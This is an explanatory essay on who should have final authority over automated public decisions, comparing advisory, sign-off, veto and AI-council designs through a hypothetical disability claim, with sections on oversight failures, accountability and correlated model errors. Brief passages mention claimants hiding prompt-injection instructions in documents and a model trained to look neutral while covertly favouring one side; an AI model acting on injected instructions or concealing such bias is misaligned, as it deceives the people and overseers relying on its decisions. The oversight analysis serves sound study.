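# Human or machine: who should have the final say over automated decisions, and who answers for them

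## What it means to have the final say over an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. The software may apply fixed rules or use a model that has learned from past cases. Public agencies use it to judge who qualifies for a social benefit, hospitals for diagnoses, employers for recruitment and banks for credit, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. People disagree about who should hold *final authority* over such decisions, meaning the power to make a decision that takes effect without approval from anyone else in the process. Most arrangements mix people and software, and the same mixture can go by several names, so it helps to follow one case through.

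### One claim, four designs

Suppose a 54-year-old named Joan Pritchard applies for a disability benefit. She has multiple sclerosis and can walk to the shops some weeks but not others. Claimants need at least eight points to qualify, and a careful reader of her file would give her eleven. The agency's AI system gives her four, so its output is a refusal. It relied on a clinic note from a good week, and it missed a hospital letter about her relapses because a clerk had scanned the page upside down.

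Under an *advisory* design, a caseworker decides and the system only recommends. He receives the whole file, with the score and a one-page summary on top. He can award the benefit, and no letter goes out until he has written a decision. The file contains everything he needs, but the summary leaves out the hospital letter, so he has to read further to see it.

Under a *sign-off* design, the system makes the decision and drafts the refusal letter, which waits in a queue until an officer clicks "approve". She too can stop the refusal before it takes effect, but her screen shows the score, the stated reasons and the draft letter, and she has to open a link to see the file. If she has 200 letters to clear in a seven-hour day, she can spend about two minutes on Pritchard's case.

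A *veto* design reverses the default, so the refusal goes out after 48 hours unless a supervisor stops it. He watches a dashboard of several thousand claims and opens those the system has marked as uncertain. Pritchard's is not among them. The supervisor could stop the refusal at any time in those two days, but he has no information that would prompt him to do so.

The *council* design has no human step. An AI council makes the decision. In this case, three models read the file separately, criticise one another's assessments and vote two to one for refusal, and the letter goes out immediately. No official can change the outcome before it takes effect. Pritchard can challenge it if the law gives her an appeal, and only she knows that a hospital letter should have counted. An appeal could follow any of the four designs. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge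 a decision and have it changed, is separate from who made the decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

Designs that include a person are usually called "human in the loop", but the term is too broad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is an operator who must prevent harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the human gives feedback that trains the model. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that AI developers use the phrase to reassure sceptics, while hardly anyone examines what the human does.

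In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial picture of the human's role with a causal one. A human is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A human is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or replace them, which is more like a switch. A simple way to apply the test is to ask what would happen if the person were away for a week. Pritchard's claim would wait under the advisory and sign-off designs, but under the veto design the refusal would go out on schedule.

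This puts the advisory and sign-off designs in one class, although the caseworker and the officer do very different amounts of thinking. It also separates sign-off from veto, which look alike on an organisation chart. An older, influential scale of automation levels placed sign-off and veto on neighbouring steps. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these steps. That seems right as far as the final say is concerned, because a human who stays silent blocks the action at level five but allows it at level six.

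A *fully automated* decision takes effect without any person considering the individual case. Every decision under the council design is fully automated. Under the veto design, so is any refusal that goes out without the supervisor opening it, and this will be most refusals because the dashboard holds several thousand claims. The label that fits a design may therefore not fit the decision a particular claimant receives.

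A person's say over a decision also depends on when they can act. The supervisor with 48 hours can still save Pritchard's claim, and Baum and Laux call his role synchronous. An auditor who reviews last month's refusals and finds the scanning fault has an asynchronous role: she protects later claimants, but Pritchard's refusal stands unless somebody reopens it. An official can also act in advance by setting a rule that the system may never refuse a claim when it could not read a page, and can revise the rule as results come in. A review is synchronous if it happens before the decision takes effect, so even a weekly review counts if the agency holds the letters until it is over.

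Some writers add a position *over* the loop, for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the weakness of this position is that people in it discover harm to individuals late. This kind of control is called institutional oversight when agencies, legislatures, auditors and courts use it to determine whether and how a system runs.

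All of these classifications depend on where the boundary of the process is drawn. The advisory design has a human in the loop if the process is deciding Pritchard's claim, but not if the process is only scoring it. Legal tests of human involvement also depend on this boundary, and they do not all place it at the same point.

### Why the person who clicks "approve" may not be an overseer

In the sign-off design, no refusal can go out without the officer's approval, but Baum and Laux argue that clicking to approve does not make her an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared for the role and can consciously monitor the process and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A person can click 200 times a day without meeting any of these conditions. Approving a system's output without independent judgement is *rubber-stamping*. *What UI Design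 Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same distinction and concludes that routine approval provides no oversight.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, because someone whose action keeps the process running is part of that process. This is partly a matter of definition. They accept that one person can fill both roles, and an officer who opens the file, finds the upside-down page and sends the draft back has plainly overseen something. Their argument does show that the two jobs conflict, because she is rewarded for keeping letters moving through the queue, while oversight requires her to hold some of them up.

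The EDPS uses a looser definition, under which a reviewer who sees the output before it takes effect can count as an overseer, but its conditions for oversight lead to much the same conclusion. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, it names four: the system must provide a means to intervene, the operator must have the information to evaluate the output, the operator must be free in practice to override it with a different decision, and the operator's intentions must fit the role. Pritchard's officer has the means to intervene, since there is a button to return the draft, but she lacks the information to evaluate it. Whether she is free to override it depends on her manager.

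Poland's employment service shows how that freedom can disappear. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers formally had the final say because they could override the category. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

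Operators are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. The EDPS says that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and build its safeguards accordingly, even if the system is designed only to advise. It also wants systems to hand over cases they are unfit to decide. Its example, which is close to Pritchard's case, is a welfare system that alerts a human when it encounters conflicting income records or undocumented hardship. This would help Pritchard only if the system detected that it had failed to read a page.

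What would turn the officer into an overseer is fairly mundane. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, asks whether

- the job description states that the operator may override the system
- operators have a maximum workload for each shift
- an operator can halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal
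- more than one person independently reviews decisions with legal effects
- the organisation plants artificial errors to see whether operators catch them.

Under the checklist, an agency also should not rely on reviewers to make up for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the agency should not put it into service.

### Whose signature, and whose choice

Even a well-prepared reviewer sees the case as the system has presented it. To explain why bosses so often sign what subordinates put before them, the economics paper "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information, and it shifts towards the subordinate when, among other things, the superior is overloaded or the decision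 is urgent. The officer with her 200 letters is an overloaded superior whose subordinate is a piece of software.

Tony Bader applies the same thought to ordinary business in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). By the time a recruiter approves a shortlist or a credit officer studies a risk score, the system has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. In Pritchard's case the default was refusal, and the decisive step was the summary that left out the hospital letter. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, offers a usable test of when sign-off is more than a formality. It requires that the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and really override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior.

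Some of the influence may lie outside the agency. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, observes that the vendor trains a language model towards certain values before any customer uses it. The customer can rewrite the instructions but cannot undo the training. Park treats this as a budget for how far the model's recommendations can move from their starting point, and a firm default takes a much larger budget to shift than a mild one. If a model, asked neutrally, favours one of two options with probability *p*, then making it even indifferent between them takes a budget of at least ½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))) nats, a unit of information. That is about 0.51 when *p* is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999.

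Park then tested four models on 20 two-way decisions. Park found that Meta's Llama was substantially less able after this kind of training than before it to change its recommendation when the context gave it legitimate reason to. The evidence for the commercial models is indirect because Park had no untrained versions to compare them with, and the scenarios came from management, not welfare offices. But if benefit systems behave similarly, an agency could hold every formal power over Pritchard's claim and still be unable to get a different recommendation from the product it bought.

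Formal authority can affect how carefully a person makes a decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses a theoretical model to show why an organisation might give a human the decision even where the AI's choice would fit the organisation's aims better: a person who holds the decision has a reason to learn about the options. A caseworker who knows that his own judgement will stand, for example, has more reason to read the file properly. Whether real caseworkers do so is an empirical question.

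### Answering for the decision

Pritchard's refusal letter may carry an official's name, and it is tempting to think that somebody is thereby accountable for it. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, asks for more. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior, and it has three parts. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum must be able to question the actor. And the forum can pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. (Writers who borrow the scheme often shorten the parts to information, debate and judgement or consequences.)

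Under this definition, the forum need not impose consequences itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still expose a failure that parliament then takes up with the minister. The definition also requires more than transparency. If an agency published the full transcript of its AI council's deliberations on Pritchard's claim, it would supply information, but no one would have to answer questions about it.

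If decisions made under the four designs were challenged before a tribunal, the caseworker could explain why he trusted the clinic note. The officer might have little to say except that the screen showed four points. The supervisor never saw the claim. The agency would have to explain why it let the council decide and what it did to check the results. An *accountability gap* exists where no person or body can fairly and effectively answer for a harmful decision, and theorists disagree about how often that happens.

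Giving a human the final say does not guarantee that the conditions for accountability are met. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies these conditions to the risk-scoring tools that American judges consult when sentencing. The judge passes the sentence, but trade secrecy blocks information about the tool, and neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has to answer for its errors in a structured forum. There are some consequences, since several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools. Rost rates accountability here as "strained", which is one analyst's judgement, though the particulars behind it are easy to check.

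### What "AI council" refers to

In business, an AI council is often a committee of people. *Creating an AI Council* (Gatimu, 2024), a Microsoft guide, describes one whose members come from legal, compliance, technology and other departments, and who review and approve an organisation's AI projects. Such a committee exercises institutional oversight. It would decide whether the benefits agency may use the scoring system, but it would never see Pritchard's file.

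The other sense, in which several models deliberate or vote, is the one that matters for final authority. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes Andrej Karpathy's description of his "LLM Council", which sends a query to several language models, has them review and rank each other's work, and leaves the final response to a "Chairman" model. Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) places this approach in a line of research in which copies of a model propose answers, criticise each other and converge.

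Microsoft now also uses the word "council" in this sense. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, announced a feature in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report and a third model sets out where they agree and differ. According to Microsoft's support page, the user then chooses between the reports or combines them, so the council's role is advisory. An AI council would have final authority only if an organisation let its joint result take effect without the user's choice.

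### Three positions

*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes government *by* algorithms, where software does much of the decision-making, from government *through* algorithms, where it is a tool under human direction, and government *with* algorithms, where people and software share the work. Positions on who should have the final say divide along roughly similar lines, though the "by" category includes systems that people supervise.

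Some people think an AI system or an AI council should have the final say over decisions it makes better than officials do. Others think a human should keep the final say over any decision that seriously affects a person, however good the system's advice. A third group would divide authority by type of decision, so that software might grant a straightforward claim on its own, but a refusal like Pritchard's would have to come from a person.

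## The case for giving an AI system or council the final decision

People who would give software the final say usually compare it with how officials and judges decide now, such as a caseworker with a backlog and a target to meet. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, treat human decision-making as a kind of algorithm and want officials to ask, case by case, whether it or a digital algorithm would work better. On this view, software only has to make fewer errors than the people it would replace, or about as many at a much lower cost.

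### Treating like cases alike

Two people with the same condition who apply for the same benefit should get the same answer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between such answers *noise*. According to a review of their book *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, even a single judge's decisions shift with mood and the weather. *Bias* is error that consistently goes in one direction, such as harshness towards one group.

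Mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose caseworkers score disability claims correctly on average, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of two points, giving a mean squared error of 4. A program that is always off by the same amount is more accurate if that amount is less than two points. So a consistent system can be somewhat biased and still more accurate than unbiased people. It can also be badly wrong, as when Joan Pritchard received four points instead of the eleven she deserved.

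*The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), an essay on the Blog of the APA, cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared bail judges with an algorithm. The strictest judges were strict with all defendants, not just the riskiest. Had they concentrated on the riskiest, they could have jailed the same number of people and reduced crime by 75.8% more, or achieved the same reduction while jailing only 48.2% as many. The essay attributes the algorithm's advantage to less bias and no noise. These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Bail also suits software unusually well because the judge's task is to predict something, whereas Pritchard's caseworker has to establish what her condition is like and apply a rule to it.

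Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, extends the argument to government agencies. Algorithms use statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts, so they can counteract cognitive biases. He accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination when either their inputs or the outcome they predict reflects it.

A fixed formula always gives the same score for the same data, but a language model may not. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model as robust on an input only if its verdict stays the same under every small variation of that input. An agency that wants consistency from a language model has to test for it, for instance by rewording a file or reordering its pages and checking whether the verdict changes.

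### From drafter to judge

Speed is the other everyday argument. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) predicted "adjudicating by algorithm" for benefit claims and licences, with large gains in speed and accuracy. Someone like Pritchard may be living on savings while she waits, so a quick decision has some value to her apart from its quality.

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) makes the fullest argument for letting software judge. He wants people to evaluate a program by its output and ignore its method. He proposes a contest in which the program and, say, ten average performers carry out the same tasks, and experts grade the results without knowing which came from the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human competitor. A program meant for the Supreme Court would compete with experienced appellate judges, and by the same logic one meant for a benefits office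 would only have to match ordinary caseworkers.

Volokh judges an opinion on questions of law by whether it persuades the panel. For questions of fact, he wants test cases where the organisers already know the truth, perhaps because they have held back a piece of evidence. Both tests are needed in a case like Pritchard's, where a well-written refusal based on the clinic note could persuade any panel that had not seen the hospital letter.

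Volokh then compares the program to a junior lawyer. A law firm checks an associate's drafts one at a time until it trusts them, and then makes the associate a partner. Volokh would promote software in the same way once judges almost never had to revise its drafts. He sees a drawback in keeping the human reviewer, who can bring back prejudices in favour of the good-looking, a friend's client or a campaign donor. The blind contest is the better part of his test, because a low revision rate is weak evidence on its own when an officer who approves 200 letters a day also revises very few.

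He would start with arbitration, where the parties can consent. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, then endorse an AI arbitrator that produced those results. Courts would come later and, in the United States, only after constitutional change. He makes all of this conditional on protection against hacking and against litigants who exploit glitches. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further and imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model, "Judge.AI", applies them. The model can also give advisory opinions in advance. Because the legislators still choose the rules, the model has final authority only over how they are applied.

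Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted a good judge's decisions, because its predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh had answered a similar objection by comparing two imaginary machines, Judge Hal, which follows programmed legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. Volokh would choose Robby if its opinions persuaded expert readers more often. Better test scores cannot settle this dispute, since Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection applies even to an accurate machine.

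### A right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for giving people affected by a decision a general right to have a human make it, and finds none sufficient: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and effects on society.

Huq answers the complaint that a machine gives no reasoned judgement by arguing that people made the judgements earlier, when they chose the training data, the features and the goal. Those choices commit the state in advance, and an official may find them harder to manipulate afterwards than the reasons in a written ruling. On individual treatment, he points out that software can receive evidence about the particular person, while human officials often rely on generalisations.

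If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, a person who sees blue and a person who only knows the odds may both believe the screen is blue, but only the first person's belief would have changed with the colour. Huq concedes that the first kind of evidence matters for blame and deterrence, but thinks it matters much less for predictions such as bail. Pritchard's hospital letter is evidence of the first kind, and Huq's reasoning suggests making sure the machine gets it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) doubt that this is enough. They argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and neglect the qualitative, which changes the nature of the decision. Their objection is somewhat weaker now that language models can read letters as well as numbers, although a rule that demands eight points pushes any decision-maker towards counting.

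Huq proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* instead of a right to a human one. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be valid turn out to be valid. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains that this right would entitle people to a good system, not to a correct result. Individual appeals can even increase the error rate. If mostly wealthy parents contest low grades that were correct, human reviewers may mistakenly raise some of them.

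This is hard on Pritchard, because an instrument can perform well across 10,000 claims and still be wrong about hers. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error, until one conscientious person looked into it. He also describes Flint, Michigan, which gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who chose where to look without it found far fewer. Stories like Taylor's spread more easily because they are about a named person, while the residents whose defective pipes stayed in the ground are mostly anonymous.

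Huq would use machines for high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, including welfare decisions, but not where there is nothing measurable to predict or where the decision calls for a morally charged judgement. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* stresses that he does not advocate replacing officials indiscriminately. He wants flawed machines improved before anyone considers replacing them with humans.

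### Bribes, and who oversees the overseers

Albania's prime minister justified an AI "minister" of public tenders by arguing that officials who cannot award contracts have nothing to offer in return for a bribe. In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Gooen asks how one could ensure that a team of 20 people keeps to 99.99% integrity, never taking a bribe or deliberately deceiving anyone. If lapses are independent, each member would have to be 99.9995% reliable. Few people would accept the constant surveillance needed to verify that, whereas developers can design software from the start to allow constant monitoring.

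Gooen also raises the old problem that if people oversee people, somebody at the top has no overseer. He suggests that well-tested AI systems could watch the leaders and report serious failures while disclosing as little private information as possible. Human evaluators would check the systems without seeing the private material.

In the discussion under the essay, Gooen says he wants AI to assist and monitor leaders, not replace them. He would trust a decision recommended by both humans and AIs more than one recommended by either alone, and he suggests requiring both to authorise sensitive actions. Supporters of machine authority can use his point about integrity, but he proposes dividing power between humans and AIs.

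A critic in the same discussion argues that a corrupt government could train a neural network to look neutral while subtly favouring one side, and that nobody could find the manipulation by inspecting the network's weights. Gooen answers that human minds are opaque too, and that AI could write conventional code with formal specifications for the key tasks. Such code works for a rule that someone can write down, like the eight-point threshold, but does not help with reading a clinic note.

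### How an AI council reaches a decision

A council is meant to reduce the dependence on any one model. Designs differ, but a full procedure has four steps.

1. *Separate opinions.* Each model writes its assessment without seeing the others, which preserves whatever independence the models have.
2. *Mutual ranking.* When the models criticise and rank one another's work, one that found the hospital letter could alert the rest, though a confident mistake could also spread.
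3. *Vote or synthesis.* Either the majority verdict wins or a chair model writes the decision.
4. *Execution.* Software sends the letter and starts or stops the payment. Until then the council has only produced text.

A council's voting rule must cover disagreement. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a simple rule for matching products to searches. If two of three models agree, their answer stands, and if all three differ, the models' confidence scores decide. Two of its models disagreed on 14.2% of test examples overall and on 26.8% in the most abstract task, so a fallback matters in practice. A chair that may depart from the rankings holds the final authority, and the other models are its advisers.

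Councils offer some protection against manipulation such as prompt injection, where a claimant hides an instruction to the model inside a document. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that committees have made AI judges more resistant to prompt injection, and proves that a majority vote is robust on an input whenever most members are robust on it and give the same verdict. An attacker then has to fool several models. A council may not help in Pritchard's case, however, because all the models receive the same upside-down scan.

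Somebody must also write the council's charter, which sets out its instructions, its voting rule and the cases it may decide. Whoever picks the members has a less visible kind of power. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, shows that several closely related models may add only about one effective vote even though each is counted in full. If one vendor's models hold three of five seats and nearly always agree, they decide almost every case. The paper's remedy is to combine the votes within each family of models into one before the final count.

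Updates raise the same question, because a new version may not behave like the one that passed the tests. An agency could freeze the versions and repeat the tests before any change, but a vendor that can withdraw a model still has power over the agency. Someone outside the council must receive its error figures and be able to suspend it without the vendor's permission. Giving people a formal chance to take part is not enough. The log of MIT Media Lab's *Who Governs*, an experiment in machine decisions on topics such as groundwater permits, lists 16 decided rounds. People had a window to take part in one of them, and it did not change the outcome.

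### What a vote adds

The mathematical case for councils goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority. With five models that are each right 90% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.9³)(0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

In 1,000 cases a single model makes 100 mistakes and the council about nine.

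Now suppose that in half of all cases the five models share one verdict, which is right 90% of the time, and that they err independently in the rest. The council's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 99.1%, or about 94.6%. It makes 54 mistakes in 1,000 cases, six times as many as before, though still fewer than one model makes. A unanimous verdict is now wrong about once in 16 times, compared with about once in 59,000 if the models always erred independently.

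Adding members to an AI council does not eliminate the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that a council's vote approaches as the council grows, in a model where one common factor links the members' errors. If each member is right with probability α and the underlying correlation is ρ, this limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 90% of the time, the limit approaches zero as ρ does, is 3.5% when ρ is 0.5, and is 10% when ρ is 1, the same as for a single member.

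### How often language models err together

The errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On a larger leaderboard the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. This is a problem for councils, because an agency would naturally choose the best models available.

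Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a council of nine models from seven families, mostly on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The usual formula for the effective number of votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, it gives 2.18 effective votes. On the main test the council was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly. Panels of people had roughly twice as many effective votes, though Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, which may favour human panels.

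*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to an official's work, giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among the models did worse than the best single model, as in most of Kohli's tests.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
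|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence inference, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence inference, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Supporters of councils can fairly reply that an agency may not know in advance which model is best. The vote on Colombian law beat the average member's score of about 75% by nearly ten points. The panel also included weak models, so shared errors are not the whole explanation. Some questions referred to documents that the models had never received.

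Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a council that can only choose among its members' answers must fail whenever all of them are wrong. Across 67 models this happened on 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test, so no vote could get more than 94.8% right, though that estimate rests on only 17 of 330 problems. Chen measured an underlying correlation of 0.78 on that test. At that correlation, the limit given above is a 7.3% error rate for members that are each right 90% of the time, so a council of any size would remove only about a quarter of their errors. The form of the question also matters. On one set of science questions, the models almost never all failed when they could choose from listed options, but they all failed on 12.7% when they had to write their own answers, as they would for a benefits file.

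Chen also found that mixing strong and weak models usually made a council's vote worse than its best member alone. When the models were of similar quality, a varied council beat repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives more support to careful selection. Councils chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ones on all ten benchmarks, though the gains were mostly small, for example 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9 on a broad knowledge test. The largest gain, 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, came on a very hard exam where the diverse councils left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. That could be a good trade for an agency that has somewhere to send the unanswered cases.

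*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same problem when it asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Each model's repeated answers varied independently around its usual answer, so averaging them removed the random variation but not the shared error.

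### One hub, many decisions

Replacing many separate officials with a single system creates a new kind of target. Someone who corrupts the system may get every procurement contract, instead of the one they would get by bribing an officer. Supporters would respond by using several vendors, tamper-evident logs and outside auditors whose job is to attack the system. Gooen asks for such auditors even for systems that only assist. These measures make the system harder to corrupt, but the council's integrity then depends on the people who appoint the auditors.

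An exhausted caseworker who misreads a file harms one claimant, but a faulty rule can affect every claimant it is applied to, as happened with the income calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Different agencies or employers may make the same error even if they buy different models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, and in a fuller simulation of the job market, the people who were hired got jobs they ranked higher when firms shared models.

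Supporters reply that a shared error is easier to repair. Once an auditor finds the scanning fault, the agency can correct it everywhere and search the logs for every claim with an unreadable page. It could not do the same for the individual habits of 500 caseworkers. But somebody has to find the fault first, and uniform mistakes give few clues. When two caseworkers disagree about the same file, their disagreement shows that something may be wrong, so the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors want to remove sometimes helps reveal errors.

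Designing the system also requires value judgments. A designer has to decide how many valid claims the agency will refuse in order to stop one false claim, and that number may escape debate if it appears only in the code. Huq's point about early human choices therefore counts both for and against automation. A written threshold is easier to inspect than the instincts of hundreds of officials, but only if the agency publishes it. If the values come from a vendor's training, the agency itself may not know what they are.

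Officials can also slow a government that wants to do something cruel or unlawful, because it needs many people to carry it out and some will object or delay. A commenter on Gooen's essay asks how far pluralism and democracy have depended on this resistance. Gooen is doubtful, since in his experience small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones, and startups get worse as they grow. The commenter replies that successful startups began with unusually good leadership, while governments inherit checks that developed over centuries.

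Huq sees a similar effect when requiring a person for every use of a power makes it more expensive, because the state will tend to use it less. He thinks this could justify keeping people in decisions about lethal drones, if it reduced drone use without seriously harming a war effort. In a benefits office, the same requirement delays awards as well as refusals.

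## The case for keeping a human as the final decision-maker

The most familiar reason for keeping a human as the final decision-maker is that people catch errors that machines miss. How often reviewers do this is an empirical question, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this reason to weaken as the technology improves. Other arguments don't depend on officials deciding better than software, and would still apply if an AI council scored every claim like Joan Pritchard's correctly.

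### Decisions that a state may not delegate

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that a state cannot legitimately hand certain decisions to software, however capable the software becomes. They call these decisions the *Non-Delegable Core*. A decision belongs to it if it does any of the following:

- determines fundamental rights
- exercises coercive power
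- has irreversible consequences
- requires a moral judgement about context that nobody can fully specify in advance.

Their examples include bail, child protection and welfare decisions, so Pritchard's refusal would probably qualify. Such a decision is legitimate only if a human takes part in making it, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the results later is not enough. Someone must be able to punish, remove or overrule that human. The human's authority must also come from the public through an unbroken chain, such as the one from voters through parliament and a minister to a civil servant. Finally, the human must answer for later consequences, including some that nobody could have fully foreseen.

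In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues base their objection on who answers for the decision and make no claim about what software lacks, so they would exclude even a program that beat experienced judges in Volokh's blind contest.

Most of the designs for handling Pritchard's claim do not meet these conditions. The council design involves no person, and the supervisor in the veto design never opens her file. The officer in the sign-off design takes part, but Engin and colleagues dismiss review by someone who lacks the capacity or authority to contest the output. Only the advisory design clearly meets the conditions, and only if the caseworker has time to read the file.

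Engin and colleagues also describe an *accountability-capability paradox*. As a system gets better, officials have less basis for second-guessing it, and an official who always defers has in effect delegated the decision. Better technology therefore makes the problem worse, and Engin and colleagues think only the design of institutions can counteract it.

Engin and colleagues argue that automated decisions are not human decisions merely because people wrote the rules. The core, they say, consists of decisions that prior rules cannot settle, and when a system applies a principle to circumstances its designers never imagined, the resulting decision is not theirs. They also argue that adding a second AI system to check the first does not help, because it lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. They concede that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier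 to inspect and contest, but say that these advantages improve the decision without supplying anyone to answer for it.

That last reply leaves unclear why a minister could answer for a caseworker's decisions but not for an AI council's. Engin and colleagues themselves say that ministers traditionally answered to parliament for every decision made under their authority, including thousands they never saw. One difference is that the caseworker is a person, whom a tribunal can question and an employer can dismiss. Engin and colleagues also say that authorisation is by its structure a relationship between humans, but this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

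Someone must also draw the boundary of the core. Engin and colleagues rely on existing constitutional and human rights traditions to identify fundamental rights, and they leave the exact boundary within welfare, immigration and criminal justice to later work. Read broadly, the criteria cover nearly everything a benefits agency does, since even recovering a small overpayment is coercive. Read narrowly, they might exclude Pritchard's refusal, because a tribunal could reverse it and award back pay. (She might have lost her home by then, which back pay would not restore.)

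A fair reply is that legal systems already work with vague boundaries. Courts decide what counts as cruel punishment or a fair hearing, and a legislature could list the non-delegable decisions in a statute that courts then interpret. Vagueness does not rule out such a list, though it is a reason to draw it up in public. But an agency cannot tell from the principle alone whether a routine award needs a human decision-maker. Requiring one also has drawbacks, and Engin and colleagues acknowledge that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

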